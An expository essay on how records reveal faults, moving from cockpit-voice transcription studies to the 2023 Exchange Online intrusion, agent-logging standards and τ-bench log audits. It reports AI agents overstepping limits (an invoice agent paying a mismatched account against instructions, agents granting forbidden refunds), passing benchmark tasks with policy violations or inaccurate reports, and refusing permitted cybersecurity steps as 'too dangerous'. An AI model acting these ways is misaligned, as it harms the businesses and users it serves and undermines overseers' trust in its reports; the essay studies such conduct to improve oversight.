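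A pilot can also respond without speaking. Nevile and Walker accept that the copilot may sometimes have nodded or reached for a control, although Nevile's research found that pilots nearly always say something as they act. In one of their examples, the captain asks the copilot to identify the beacons, and the extract ends with 21.1 seconds of silence. The official transcript shows that the beacons' identifying Morse signals sounded in the cockpit during that time, and that the copilot then reported he had identified both. He had skipped the "okay" but was doing what the captain asked. A reader of the detailed extract alone would probably think he had ignored the captain.

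In another example, whether there was a silence depends on who was speaking. The captain corrects the way the copilot is setting up the navigation system, and a few seconds later somebody says "righto". The official transcript attributes the word to the copilot, which makes it a reply. Nevile and Walker attribute it to the captain and present the passage as a case of the copilot staying silent after a correction. Roberts and Robinson found that trained transcribers usually agree about who is talking, but here the two transcripts differ, and whether the copilot replied depends on which one is right.

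The best evidence of missing speech in this case comes from checking a plain transcript against the company's operations manual and the flight data. The manual required the pilot who was not flying to call out any descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute and any drift of 5 degrees or more from the approach track. The flight data recorder shows that the captain exceeded both limits, but the copilot makes neither call on the tape.

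A reviewer needs much the same things to find a missing response in an agent log. The log must record the event that called for a response, including its content, and the time and order of what followed. It must also cover every channel through which a response could have come. To know that a response was expected, the reviewer needs a source outside the log, such as a written rule or a record of what agents normally do.

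Suppose an agent is moving a clinic's appointments to a new calendar. The import tool returns a success status and a warning that it skipped 14 entries. The agent then emails the staff that the calendar is ready, and no later step deals with the 14 entries. A log with only the type and status of each action would show a successful import and a sent email. If the log includes the warning, a reviewer can search the later steps for a response and find none. The agent may still have looked at the entries and decided they were duplicates, but the reviewer could not see this without the agent's reasoning text, just as a cockpit microphone cannot pick up a nod.

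In such a case, the overlap figures suggest also checking how often agents pass over warnings of this kind in runs that end well. If they pass over most of them, passing over one is weak evidence of a fault.

### The exchange that set the altitude

None of the detailed extracts covers the moment when the crew settled on 2,300 feet. Nevile and Walker say they chose to study the setting of the error rather than the error itself. The official transcript does cover that moment, and the exchange runs smoothly. The captain asks to be given the minima once they have passed the next beacon, and the copilot says "OK". About forty seconds later, the copilot reports that they are over the beacon and can go "down to twenty-three". The captain repeats the number and asks for the landing gear, less than a minute before the recording ends.

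A search for missing replies would have found nothing wrong here, because both pilots answered when an answer was due. A reader can discover that their number was wrong only by comparing it with the approach chart. The official investigators thought the captain's prompt repetition may have made things worse by removing any doubt the copilot still had. It was the kind of read-back the copilot had failed to give during the briefing, but this time it confirmed a mistake.

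The official transcript gives the copilot's words twenty seconds before he reports the altitude as "two four (um)? three". The investigators suggest that he was looking up the minimum on a chart and had seen the figures 2,400 and 2,300. The two pilots used charts from different publishers, and the investigators thought he was probably reading the captain's but could not be sure. More detailed transcription might have made his words clearer, but it could not have shown which chart he was looking at, since the recorder captured only sound.

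### What the detailed transcript added

The original investigators had already listed the pilots' difficult relationship and poor teamwork as the first two of seven significant factors in their report. Most of the evidence came from the tape, but some came from people who knew the crew. The copilot had complained to a colleague about the captain's criticism on a flight the day before the accident. The words on the tape also showed the problem fairly plainly. When the captain asked about the instrument warning, the copilot said he had been doing paperwork and couldn't do everything, and the captain replied, "well you're expected to".

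According to Nevile and Walker, the investigators thought they had ample evidence but had trouble substantiating their conclusions precisely. The bureau therefore looked for better methods and commissioned Nevile and another linguist, A. J. Liddicoat, to analyse the tape. The linguists' conclusions agreed with the official ones. The finer transcript provided specific moments that others could check, instead of a general impression that the two men were not getting on. This is useful in a report that people may dispute, but it is a smaller achievement than finding a problem that the plain transcript had hidden.

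Agreement between the two analyses would be stronger evidence if the second had been done blind. Nevile and Walker knew that the aircraft had crashed, and they cite the official report and its conclusions about the crew. Conversation analysts try to approach a recording with an open mind, which they call "unmotivated looking", but this is hard to do when the recording ends in a crash.

Much of this evidence could be interpreted another way. If the same pilots had landed safely, a reader might see a brisk captain who catches errors quickly and says thank you. The 1.8 seconds of silence after "minimum" would probably attract no attention. We notice it because we know the copilot later set the wrong altitude.

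*The Process*, a page on erebus.co.nz about how to transcribe cockpit recordings, warns that a transcriber may give a phrase a meaning based only on supposition. It recommends that transcribers work together, with help from pilots who currently fly the same type of aircraft, and that they treat a passage as unintelligible if they disagree significantly. By that standard, the speaker of "righto" should probably stay unknown.

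In a fairer test, analysts would read plain and detailed transcripts from accident flights and ordinary ones, without being told which flights had ended in accidents, to see whether the extra detail helped them identify the crews in trouble. Nobody appears to have run such a test, though Nevile already had video of airline crews on scheduled flights that could have served for comparison.

Even a good result would leave the cause of this accident uncertain. Nevile and Walker argue that the pilots' way of talking made an error more likely to occur and to go unnoticed, which is plausible, but one flight cannot establish it. The official report also attributes the accident to an unusual approach, an inadequate briefing and a high workload. Before the approach, the captain had asked the copilot to dim his light, which may have made the chart harder to read. A copilot who got on very well with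 his captain could have taken the wrong figure from the same table.

### The follow-up and later use

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau then asked Nevile to try the method on five occurrences. *Communication in context* (Nevile, 2006) lists them as two Boeing 747 incidents, the Westwind accident again, and occurrences involving a Fairchild turboprop and a small Cessna. The official report on each had already identified communication as a problem, so these cases could not show whether the method would find problems that investigators had missed or raise false alarms about a crew that was working well. The analyses are confidential, and the public part of the project is a guide for investigators.

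The guide is more cautious about silence than the 2005 paper. Nevile says silence is routine in aviation and not necessarily a problem. He advises investigators to ask what came just before and after it, whether someone was busy at the instrument panel, who was due to speak, and whether the people in the cockpit treated the silence as unusual. Those questions would have helped with the 21.1 seconds when the copilot was listening for Morse code.

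He also reports that the transcripts and analyses for the five cases, together with the guide, took about a month of full-time work. Like Selting and colleagues, he expects transcribers to use the finest detail for passages that already look important, but he sees the same risk Jefferson did of missing something elsewhere on the tape.

Later published work has come mainly from researchers and trainers. *CRM in the Cockpit* (2025) applies conversation analysis to the crew of United Airlines Flight 232, which crashed at Sioux City, Iowa. *Making Sense of Culture in the Cockpit* does the same for a Japan Airlines crash in which the first officer hinted at his safety concerns without stating them. Those hints were in his words, so a plain transcript may have been enough to reveal them. In *Interventionist applied conversation analysis*, Tuccio, Esser and colleagues (2016) instead tested collaborative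 transcription as a way to teach teamwork to flight crews.

Cherry (2025), in *Authority, Emotion, and Communication Breakdown*, studied the transcript of Air France Flight 447, drawing partly on conversation analysis. An analyst with only a transcript cannot restore the short gaps and overlaps it leaves out, and access to cockpit tapes is usually restricted. No accident agency appears to have published an assessment of whether detailed transcription improved its investigations.

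## The 2023 Exchange Online intrusion and the choice of what agents log

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read mail in Microsoft-hosted accounts at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The State Department noticed first because it paid for a more detailed log than most customers had, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a US panel of government and industry experts that investigated serious cyberattacks.

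### An event that only some customers could see

Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, can record a MailItemsAccessed event when a person or program opens mail. In 2023 customers received these events only with Purview Audit (Premium), which came with the State Department's costlier G5 licence. The department's security staff had used the events to write their own alert rules, which listed every application that opened the department's mailboxes and checked each one for unusual behaviour.

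One rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts on 16 June. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had given false alarms before. Staff rated the alerts moderate but investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

To do this, they needed only metadata showing which application had opened which mailbox, not the text of any email. The cheaper log failed other customers because it lacked one type of event, and longer entries for the events it did contain would not have helped. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later reproduced the intruders' method of taking mail and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided generating that type of event.

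The Commerce Department had no such licence. Microsoft told it about the intrusion on 23 June and switched on the fuller logging, but this captured only activity from then on. Microsoft also gave the department extracts from other logs. Microsoft first dated the access to Commerce's data to 21 June, but later logs showed access on 6 June. The British victims lacked the fuller log too, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity.

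The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Microsoft had never collected the earlier events for Commerce. This seems inconsistent with CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025), which says that Microsoft identified the victims by searching MailItemsAccessed events for unexpected application identifiers. Microsoft told Commerce that some of its information came from logs that only Microsoft's own teams could access, which may explain the difference. In either case, Commerce could not examine the evidence itself.

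How long Microsoft kept its logs also mattered. Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but the board heard that it may have begun earlier, because logs were normally kept for only 30 days.

An organisation had to buy the log to have a chance of detecting the intrusion, and then had to analyse it. Few organisations analysed MailItemsAccessed in detail because of its volume, and smaller ones would have struggled to. The State Department drew on three years of experience with odd mailbox activity to write its rules. Since few, if any, of the other victims had the log, nobody can tell how many would have spotted the intrusion with it.

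### How Microsoft changed its logging

In July 2023 Microsoft announced in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that it would give more customers these logs at no extra cost. Microsoft moved about 30 event types to its standard audit product, including MailItemsAccessed and records of what users search for in their mail. It also doubled the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. Premium customers still get a year of retention by default and can pay to keep logs for ten years.

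The rollout ran from September 2023 to June 2024. When CISA published its guide in January 2025, customers still had to activate two of the logs themselves, and auditing was off by default on several small-business licences.

The board recommended more broadly that cloud companies stop selling detailed security logs as an extra. It said every access to a customer's business data, including access by the cloud company itself, should produce a log entry that the customer can read for free for at least six months.

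### Where, what and how to log

Companies that run AI agents now face a similar choice about which events to record. Wang and colleagues compare agent logging systems on ten criteria, grouped by where a system records, what it records and how.

| Dimension | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Where | The whole run; each call to a model or tool; messages between agents or between systems |
| What | Context, such as which agent acted and in what state; inputs and results; runtime metadata; reasoning; permissions |
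| How | From inside the agent's own software; from outside, at a boundary such as a gateway or the operating system |

In these terms, MailItemsAccessed is metadata recorded at a boundary. The mail service writes the event no matter which program opens the mail, so the record does not depend on that program's cooperation. This independence is a good reason to have something other than an agent's own software record some of the agent's actions. CISA warns that intruders often disable or tamper with logging, and an agent with permission to edit its own log files could also damage them, even by accident.

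Wang and colleagues found that most systems record from inside, and only a few also observe from outside. Most also record individual model and tool calls well but are less consistent about recording the links between agents. If one agent asks another to delete a file, for example, an auditor may find a good record of the deletion but no record of which agent requested it.

Adding fields to a log does not necessarily make it sufficient, because different questions need different records. Wang and colleagues suggest removing one type of record at a time to see which analyses stop working. This would show the minimum an operator needs to log for each purpose, but they list it as future work, so for now operators have to guess what that minimum is.

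### What the common format records by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines shared formats for monitoring software. It calls the record of one timed operation, such as a single model call, a span. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models and tools, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers whole agents. Both leave content out unless the operator opts in.

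| Recorded by default, where available | Recorded only if the operator opts in |
|---|---|
| Type of operation, start and end times, type of any error | Standing instructions to the model |
| Model and provider, number of tokens in and out | Messages sent to the model and its replies |
| Name of the tool and an identifier for the call | Arguments sent to the tool and the result it returned |
| Name, identifier and version of the agent | Definitions of the tools available to the model |

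OpenTelemetry's reasons for this default are that prompts and outputs are often large and sensitive, that storing them can be expensive, and that regulations may restrict who can see them. Engineers who need to know why a service is slow may have no legitimate reason to read its users' messages.

Even an operator who opts in may not get a complete record. The field for a tool's result applies only to successful calls, so for a failed call a reviewer may have little more than an error type such as "timeout". Software that follows the conventions may also let operators shorten long messages.

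These defaults could still change, because OpenTelemetry labels the conventions as in development. The project now maintains them in a separate repository, according to its notice *Moved*.

Redpanda, a data-streaming company, uses the same format in its product for running agents but chose the opposite default. According to Redpanda's *How Observability Works*, the product's agent logs, which the company calls "transcripts", include the full prompts and responses unless the customer sets an agent to record metadata only, a setting the company recommends for regulated or sensitive traffic. An auditor therefore needs to know which setting was in use during the run, as well as which product.

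A sample log entry in Redpanda's documentation illustrates what metadata leaves out. It shows that an agent called a tool named "get_quote" and that the call took 0.4 seconds and succeeded. It also has identifiers linking the call to a conversation and to the rest of the run. A reader can't tell from it what the agent wanted a quote for or what price came back.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets logging rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Article 12 requires such a system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to three purposes:

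- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation

Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs, when they are under its control, for a period suited to the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the organisation using the system.

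The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

None of the three articles mentions prompts, tool results or reasoning text. A provider has to work out which events are relevant to the purposes in Article 12, and two providers could decide differently for similar agents. If the main risk is that an agent rejects job applicants for bad reasons, a log of times and statuses would hardly help anyone identify it. But the Act does not specify how much content would be enough.

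Article 12 is more specific only about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs from these systems must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An auditor could use such a log to examine false matches. The log need not contain images that produced no match, so the auditor may be unable to find people the system should have recognised.

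Many agents fall outside these rules. An agent that pays a company's invoices, like the one in the next example, would not normally count as high-risk.

### One run at three capture levels

Suppose a publisher uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads an invoice from Harrow Paper, checks the bank account against the supplier records and pays. With metadata only, part of the log might look like this:

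```
14:02:10  read_invoice     ok   0.4 s
14:02:11  model call       ok   3.0 s   2,410 tokens in, 58 out
14:02:14  check_supplier   ok   0.2 s
14:02:14  model call       ok   4.6 s   2,530 tokens in, 91 out
14:02:19  pay_invoice      ok   1.1 s
```

Nothing looks wrong here. The second level adds what the agent sent to each tool and what came back:

```
14:02:10  read_invoice     ok   0.4 s
          arguments:  file "harrow-2207.pdf"
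          result:     amount 1,840.00; account ending 4471;
                      "Please note our new bank details"
14:02:14  check_supplier   ok   0.2 s
          arguments:  supplier "Harrow Paper"; account ending 4471
          result:     no match; account on file ends 9032
14:02:19  pay_invoice      ok   1.1 s
          arguments:  amount 1,840.00; account ending 4471
          result:     payment accepted
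```

The "ok" beside check_supplier meant only that the tool had run. Its answer was that the account did not match, and the agent paid anyway. The third level adds the full prompt and reasoning text for each model call. Here is the call just before the payment, with most of the prompt cut:

```
14:02:14  model call       ok   4.6 s   2,530 tokens in, 91 out
          prompt:     [...] "If a supplier's account has changed,
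                      do not pay. Ask the finance office." [...]
          reasoning:  "The account is not the one on file, but the
                      invoice mentions new bank details, so the
                      file is probably out of date."
```

An auditor might ask five questions about this run. The table shows which of them the auditor could answer from each log, and roughly how large each log would be for a run of 1,000 steps.

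| | Metadata only | Plus tool arguments and results | Plus full prompts and reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tools did the agent call, and did any call fail? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did it pay the amount and account on the invoice? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the supplier check report a mismatch? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did its instructions tell it to stop? | No | No | Yes |
| What reason did it give for paying? | No | No | Yes, if it wrote one |
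| Size for 1,000 steps | 1.4 MB | 4.6 MB | 5.4 MB to about 700 MB |

None of the logs can show whether the account ending 4471 belongs to Harrow Paper, so the auditor would have to ask the supplier. The agent's stated reason may also be incomplete. Experiments would be needed to find out whether reasoning text helps reviewers detect faults.

The sizes assume that each step consists of one model call and one tool call. Redpanda's sample entry is about 700 characters long, so two such entries per step come to 1.4 MB over 1,000 steps. The sizes also assume 3,200 characters per step for tool arguments and results, which is modest if the agent reads web pages or long files, and 800 for the model's own text.

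The wide range at the third level comes from repetition. The software usually sends the model the whole history of the run at every call, so each prompt contains most of the one before. If the opening prompt has $p$ characters and each step adds $g$, the prompts for $n$ steps add up to

$$np + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

If the opening prompt has 8,000 characters and each step adds 4,000, storing the full prompt at every step takes about 2 GB for 1,000 steps. Real systems shorten the history when it gets too long. If they cap each prompt at 800,000 characters, or roughly 200,000 tokens, the total falls to about 700 MB.

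A logger can avoid nearly all of this by storing each message once and keeping a short list of the messages that went into each prompt. The log then takes about 5.4 MB and loses nothing, as long as the logger also saves any summary that replaced older messages. OpenTelemetry's opt-in field for input messages holds the chat history sent with each call, so an operator who just switches it on could end up with the larger log.

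On these figures, going from the first level to the second roughly triples the size of the log and lets a reviewer answer two more questions, including the one whose answer reveals the fault. Going from the second to the third adds less than a fifth to the log's size if the logger stores each message once.

### Making a thin log from a rich one

Anyone who has the third log can make the second by deleting the prompts and reasoning text, and the first by also deleting the tool arguments and results. Redpanda already does something like this. Its raw data includes the network requests behind each tool call, while its transcript view shows only the agent's own steps.

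The reverse is impossible because different runs can leave the same thin log. Suppose the next invoice comes from a supplier whose account does match. The agent makes the same calls in the same order, and each returns "ok". The times and token counts differ slightly, but nobody could tell from them which supplier had the wrong account.

Unlike a transcriber, who could go back to the tape, someone reviewing an agent run usually has no recording to go back to. The Commerce Department had the same problem in June 2023, when it got the fuller logging too late to see what had already happened.

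Sampling has the same effect on whole runs. Monitoring systems often keep only a fraction of their spans to save space, and a reviewer can't recover the rest. OpenTelemetry recommends that software which saves content to a separate store do so even when the system drops the matching span. An operator who samples could then keep the content of every run, though without some of the timings.

### Privacy and secrets

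All this favours capturing as much as possible, but a full agent log is risky to keep because it is a second copy of much of what the agent read. Someone who stole the full log of an agent that sorts an ambassador's mail would have the mail itself, whereas the State Department's MailItemsAccessed log would have shown them who opened which mailboxes.

Logs can also pick up secrets that nobody meant to store. An agent setting up a server may open a file of passwords, which are then logged as part of the tool result. More people may be able to read the log than the file, and the passwords may remain in the log after someone deletes the file.

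Leaving content out of the log protects people if the log leaks, but makes it harder to discover whether the agent is leaking their data. Wang and colleagues describe AgentLeak, a research project that compares agents' final outputs with the messages they send one another. Sensitive information can spread through those messages without appearing in the output. An operator that records only metadata will know that two agents exchanged a message but not that it contained somebody's medical history.

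The logger can redact sensitive values before it writes them. In the invoice example, the last four digits of each account number were enough to reveal the mismatch. Where even those are too sensitive, the logger can replace each number with a code calculated from the number and a secret key. The same account always gets the same code, so a reviewer can compare accounts without seeing their numbers. If the code were calculated without a key, an attacker could find the account number by trying every possible one, because account numbers are short.

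Redaction software that searches for known patterns will miss a password in an unusual format, and it may remove something a reviewer needs. Redpanda's separate audit log, which records who changed or accessed what, hides supported secret fields, but Redpanda warns that names and other details may stay visible and that the software may shorten or omit some data. Data redacted at capture can't be recovered from the log, so the log should at least mark where each redaction happened.

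For live systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes of data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing message content separately and putting only a reference to it in the span. Engineers can then see the timings, while only a smaller group can open the messages. The operator can also delete the content sooner than the metadata. OpenTelemetry has not yet documented a common way to record the references, so an auditor may need a different method for each system.

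CISA advises giving people only the permissions they need, and Microsoft's audit product has a role for people who only need to read and export logs. Operators should check what each role includes. In Redpanda, for example, Admin is the only built-in role that can read transcripts, but every built-in policy template from "Read only" upwards also grants that access.

### Storage costs and retention

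Storage is cheap if the logger avoids repetition. Suppose a company does 1,000 runs a day, each of 1,000 steps, and keeps the logs for 180 days. At an assumed price of two US cents per gigabyte per month, the metadata would cost about $5 a month. The full content would cost about $20 a month if the logger stored each message once, and about $2,600 if it stored the whole prompt again at every step. Monitoring services often charge much more per gigabyte, but for many companies privacy will be the stronger reason to limit what they keep.

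Deleting content early limits the damage from a leak, and Microsoft offers its premium customers retention periods as short as 7 or 30 days. But early deletion can also remove evidence. In the 2023 intrusion, the intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, so a 30-day log would have lost the earliest records by the time anyone looked. Where the EU AI Act applies, an operator who treats the content as part of the required log would also have to keep it for six months, unless data protection law requires otherwise.

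Wang and colleagues suggest that a logging system could record more detail once it detects suspicious behaviour. This would save space and limit exposure, but it would miss whatever happened before the alert, as the Commerce Department's logging did. In the invoice example, the payment might already have gone through by then.

For many agents, it would be better to record the full content of every run, keep it in a restricted store for a few weeks, and delete it unless an alert or complaint comes in. The metadata could stay for six months or longer. Problems that appear after the content is deleted would still be hard to investigate, so the retention period for content should depend on how long such problems usually take to appear. A supplier waiting for a missing payment will probably complain within a month or two, but an applicant whom an agent wrongly rejected may never learn of the mistake.

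## An airline customer-service benchmark: pass marks compared with full logs

Operators who keep full logs still have to decide how much of them to read. People who compare AI agents often read none. They run the agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an automatic grader, and count how many tasks each agent passes. A pass or fail mark is the broadest possible record of a run, with even less detail than a metadata log, which lists the tools the agent called.

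*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, by Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, compares agents' marks on an airline customer-service benchmark with the logs of their runs.

### How τ-bench Airline works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *τ-bench* (2024). A second language model plays a customer, following its own instructions about what the customer wants. The agent talks to this customer over several turns, uses database tools to look up and change bookings, and has to follow the airline's written policy. In one example, the customer asks to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids this, so the agent should refuse and offer to cancel and rebook. The grader mainly checks whether the final state of the database matches the answer key.

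Kirgis and colleagues evaluated 13 models on the 50 airline tasks, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leading models at the end of 2025. Their measure, pass^5, estimates how often an agent would succeed on all five of five attempts at a task:

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n_i}{k}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, $n_i$ the number of attempts at task $i$, $c_i$ the number that succeeded, and $k$ is 5. With exactly five attempts, a task counts only if all five succeeded. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of success on each attempt would succeed on all five only 33 per cent of the time.

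### Faults in half the tasks

The 13 models averaged 20.8 per cent. To find out whether some of the tasks caused this low average, Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks with a success rate below 5 per cent across all agents and tasks that the more capable models failed relatively often. They used these to write a rubric, a step-by-step procedure for classifying a log.

Two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied the rubric to failed runs, using the policy, the full log and the answer key. They flagged a run if the agent had followed the policy and reasonably done what the customer wanted, and if a fault in the benchmark best explained the failure. Kirgis and colleagues then checked the tasks by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50.

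| Kind of fault | Tasks | Example | What a reader needs to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer key conflicts with the policy | 9 | The key expects a basic economy cancellation that the policy does not allow | The policy and the answer key |
| The simulated customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The instructions don't specify which booking to cancel | Those instructions and the conversation |
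| The database or grader has an error | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price | Tool results and the grader's decision |

An agent that made a real mistake would get the same fail mark as one that ran into any of these faults. Even a very detailed record of the agent's own actions would not be enough to identify some of these faults. On one task, the grader rejected correct actions because of a data-type error, and a reader could confirm this only by seeing what the grader received and how it decided. Kirgis and colleagues recommend logging both.

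When they dropped the 25 faulty tasks, the average rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. They conclude that the original benchmark understated the agents' ability by about half.

### How much of the rise comes from selection

Since the dropped tasks were exactly half of the benchmark, the two averages imply the score on them:

$$2 \times 20.8 - 40.0 = 1.6 \text{ per cent}$$

Almost no model could pass these tasks reliably. Removing half the questions from any test will nearly double the average score if nobody gets those questions right, whether they are faulty or just hard. A low success rate was one of the reasons for suspecting that a task was faulty, and the rubric excludes any run that passed. The doubling alone therefore can't show that faults were lowering the agents' scores.

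The descriptions of the faults are better evidence because anyone can check whether an answer key has the wrong date of birth, or whether a task involves cancelling a booking for a date that has already passed. Kirgis and colleagues learned only after finishing their analysis that a team at Amazon had also flagged 24 of the 50 tasks by hand. The two teams agreed on 41 tasks, a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.64.

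Both teams flagged the same 20 tasks. Dropping only those would put the average on the remaining 30 at between 33 and 35 per cent, still far above 20.8 per cent. But the Amazon team may also have been more likely to flag tasks that agents kept failing, so its agreement does not rule out selection bias.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the 26 tasks that the Amazon team had not flagged. Agents were more accurate on these than on the full benchmark, and their stated confidence matched their results better. Faulty marking would produce this pattern, because an agent looks overconfident when it solves a task but is marked as failing due to a wrong answer key. Dropping hard tasks could also produce it, if the agents had been overconfident about them.

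Repairing the 25 tasks and running the agents again would show how much the faults had lowered the agents' scores. If the repaired tasks were as easy as the others, 40 per cent would be about right for the whole benchmark. If they were harder, the true figure would be lower.

The choice of which cases to review also affects estimates of how common faults are. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected long-document benchmark, drew its corrections from a "biased slice" of questions that one system had answered confidently but were marked wrong. This method found errors efficiently, but the error rate for the whole benchmark remains unmeasured.

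### Passes that should not count

An audit of failures can only raise scores, but τ-bench also passes some runs that it should fail. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to leave the booking alone. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses, and it passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks. Since it does the same thing on every attempt, its pass^5 would also be 38 per cent, nearly twice the average of the 13 models on the full benchmark.

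Finding undeserved passes requires reading the logs of successful runs. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 check three models' logs on six points, including whether the agent followed the policy, reported data accurately and did what it claimed to have done. They then counted a pass only if the run had no violations.

| Airline tasks | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
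|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate by the benchmark's grader | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Success rate without any violation | 44% | 30% | 9% |

The extra checks changed the ranking on τ-bench's other set of tasks, which simulates a shop. Mistral scored 68 per cent to Kimi's 61 on the ordinary marks, but 16 per cent to Kimi's 27 once violations counted.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline passes that GPT-5 had rejected and agreed with about 94 per cent of the rejections, which is good evidence that most of the violations were real. They do not report a similar check of the passes GPT-5 had accepted, so the number of violations it missed is unknown. GPT-5 also judged its own runs as well as those of competing models. The standard is strict, since misstating a rule disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised refund does.

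Errors in the benchmark may also have caused some of the violations. When the answer key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids, an agent can pass only by breaking the policy. A reviewer who has the full log but not the answer key might blame the agent.

Fail marks can also hide differences between agents. Kirgis and colleagues selected 13 of the 25 sound tasks, each with a simulated customer instructed to press for something the policy forbids. They used a language model to look for runs where the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

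An airline would care about this difference, because an agent that mishandles a search costs it much less than one that refunds anybody who argues. The exact ratio is less certain. Each model had only 65 runs, five at each of 13 tasks, so a fourfold difference could depend on a handful of them. Kirgis and colleagues also report how accurately their judges identified faulty tasks, but not how accurately they identified persuasion.

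### Judges that need judging

Five attempts by each of 13 models at each of 50 tasks make 3,250 runs. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human checks on language-model judges, spent about 20 minutes on each τ-bench run. At that pace, reading all 3,250 runs by hand would take more than 1,000 hours.

Kirgis and colleagues therefore had language models read the logs first. The main objection they raise to this method is that a judge applying a complicated rubric to a long log may be as unreliable as the agent it is judging, and someone then has to evaluate the judge. Having the best models read million-token logs several times is also expensive, and an evaluator with a fixed budget might learn more by paying for extra runs or tasks.

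They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a given text is far easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a poor agent can still be a competent judge. On cost, they point out that the judge reads each log only a few times while the rubric is being refined, whereas an agent reprocesses its context at every step. They also think an evaluator learns more from reading a few logs closely than from additional runs.

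The team's own results partly support the judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33 tasks, including 24 of the 25 that the team considered faulty. GPT-5 flagged 35, including 23 of the faulty ones. Claude's flags work well as a first filter, since a team that hand-checked only those 33 tasks would have skipped 16 sound tasks and missed one faulty one. They would have been misleading as a final verdict because they put two thirds of the benchmark in doubt.

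Even these error rates depend on whose labels are right. Claude flagged nine tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound, and the Amazon team had also flagged four of them.

A language-model judge's error rate may also depend on which agent it is judging. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested four such judges on two customer-service agents and found this dependence in all four. One judge reversed a nine-point gap between the agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's grader ignored. The judge was wrong if the habit was harmless, but τ-bench's grader also ignores some broken rules, so a judge that disagrees with it may have detected a real problem.

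Li recommends that people check a sample of current runs from both agents being compared. A judge's accuracy on last year's agent is a poor substitute, because correcting for the judge's old errors can make the new comparison worse.

### Choosing which runs to read

For reviewers who can read only some of the runs, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* recommends sampling by outcome, by length and by error messages. (Its first author, Magda Dubois, is not the John Du Bois of the transcription handbook.) It helps to read passes as well as failures, and to look at tasks where repeated attempts gave different results and cases where an agent solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

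A successful run with suspiciously few steps may have used a shortcut the benchmark's designers did not intend, and a run that came close to its step limit may indicate a broken tool or a badly designed task. The guide recommends sampling rare but serious matters, such as conversations about a mental health crisis, more heavily than their share of the collection would justify.

Once a reviewer has found an interesting moment, reading about five turns before and after it can be more useful than reading the whole log. If an airline agent grants a forbidden refund, the preceding turns will often show whether the customer pressed for it. The reviewer would also need the policy, which may be thousands of words earlier in the log. Like GAT 2's advice to transcribe selected passages finely, this works only if the reviewer has some way to find the right passage.

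A keyword search is the easiest way to find such places, but it can miss most of them. Magda Dubois and colleagues evaluated agents on cybersecurity challenges, and the agents scored lower than expected. When the researchers read some of the low-scoring runs, they found that the agents sometimes declined a step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few cases, but the models phrased their refusals in many ways, some without any obvious keyword.

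They replaced the search with a language model that sorted each run into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. While checking its results, they noticed that some agents had given up after declaring a challenge unsolvable, so they widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this. They advise reviewers to also sample runs that a scan did not flag, because reading only the flagged runs will never reveal what the scan missed.

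The number of attempts to read per task depends on the kind of fault. A wrong answer key affects every attempt at its task, so a few logs from each task may be enough. An agent's own errors can appear in some attempts and not others. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models repeatedly on simulated office tasks and compared the database before and after each run to detect damage, such as the deletion of a record the agent should have left alone.

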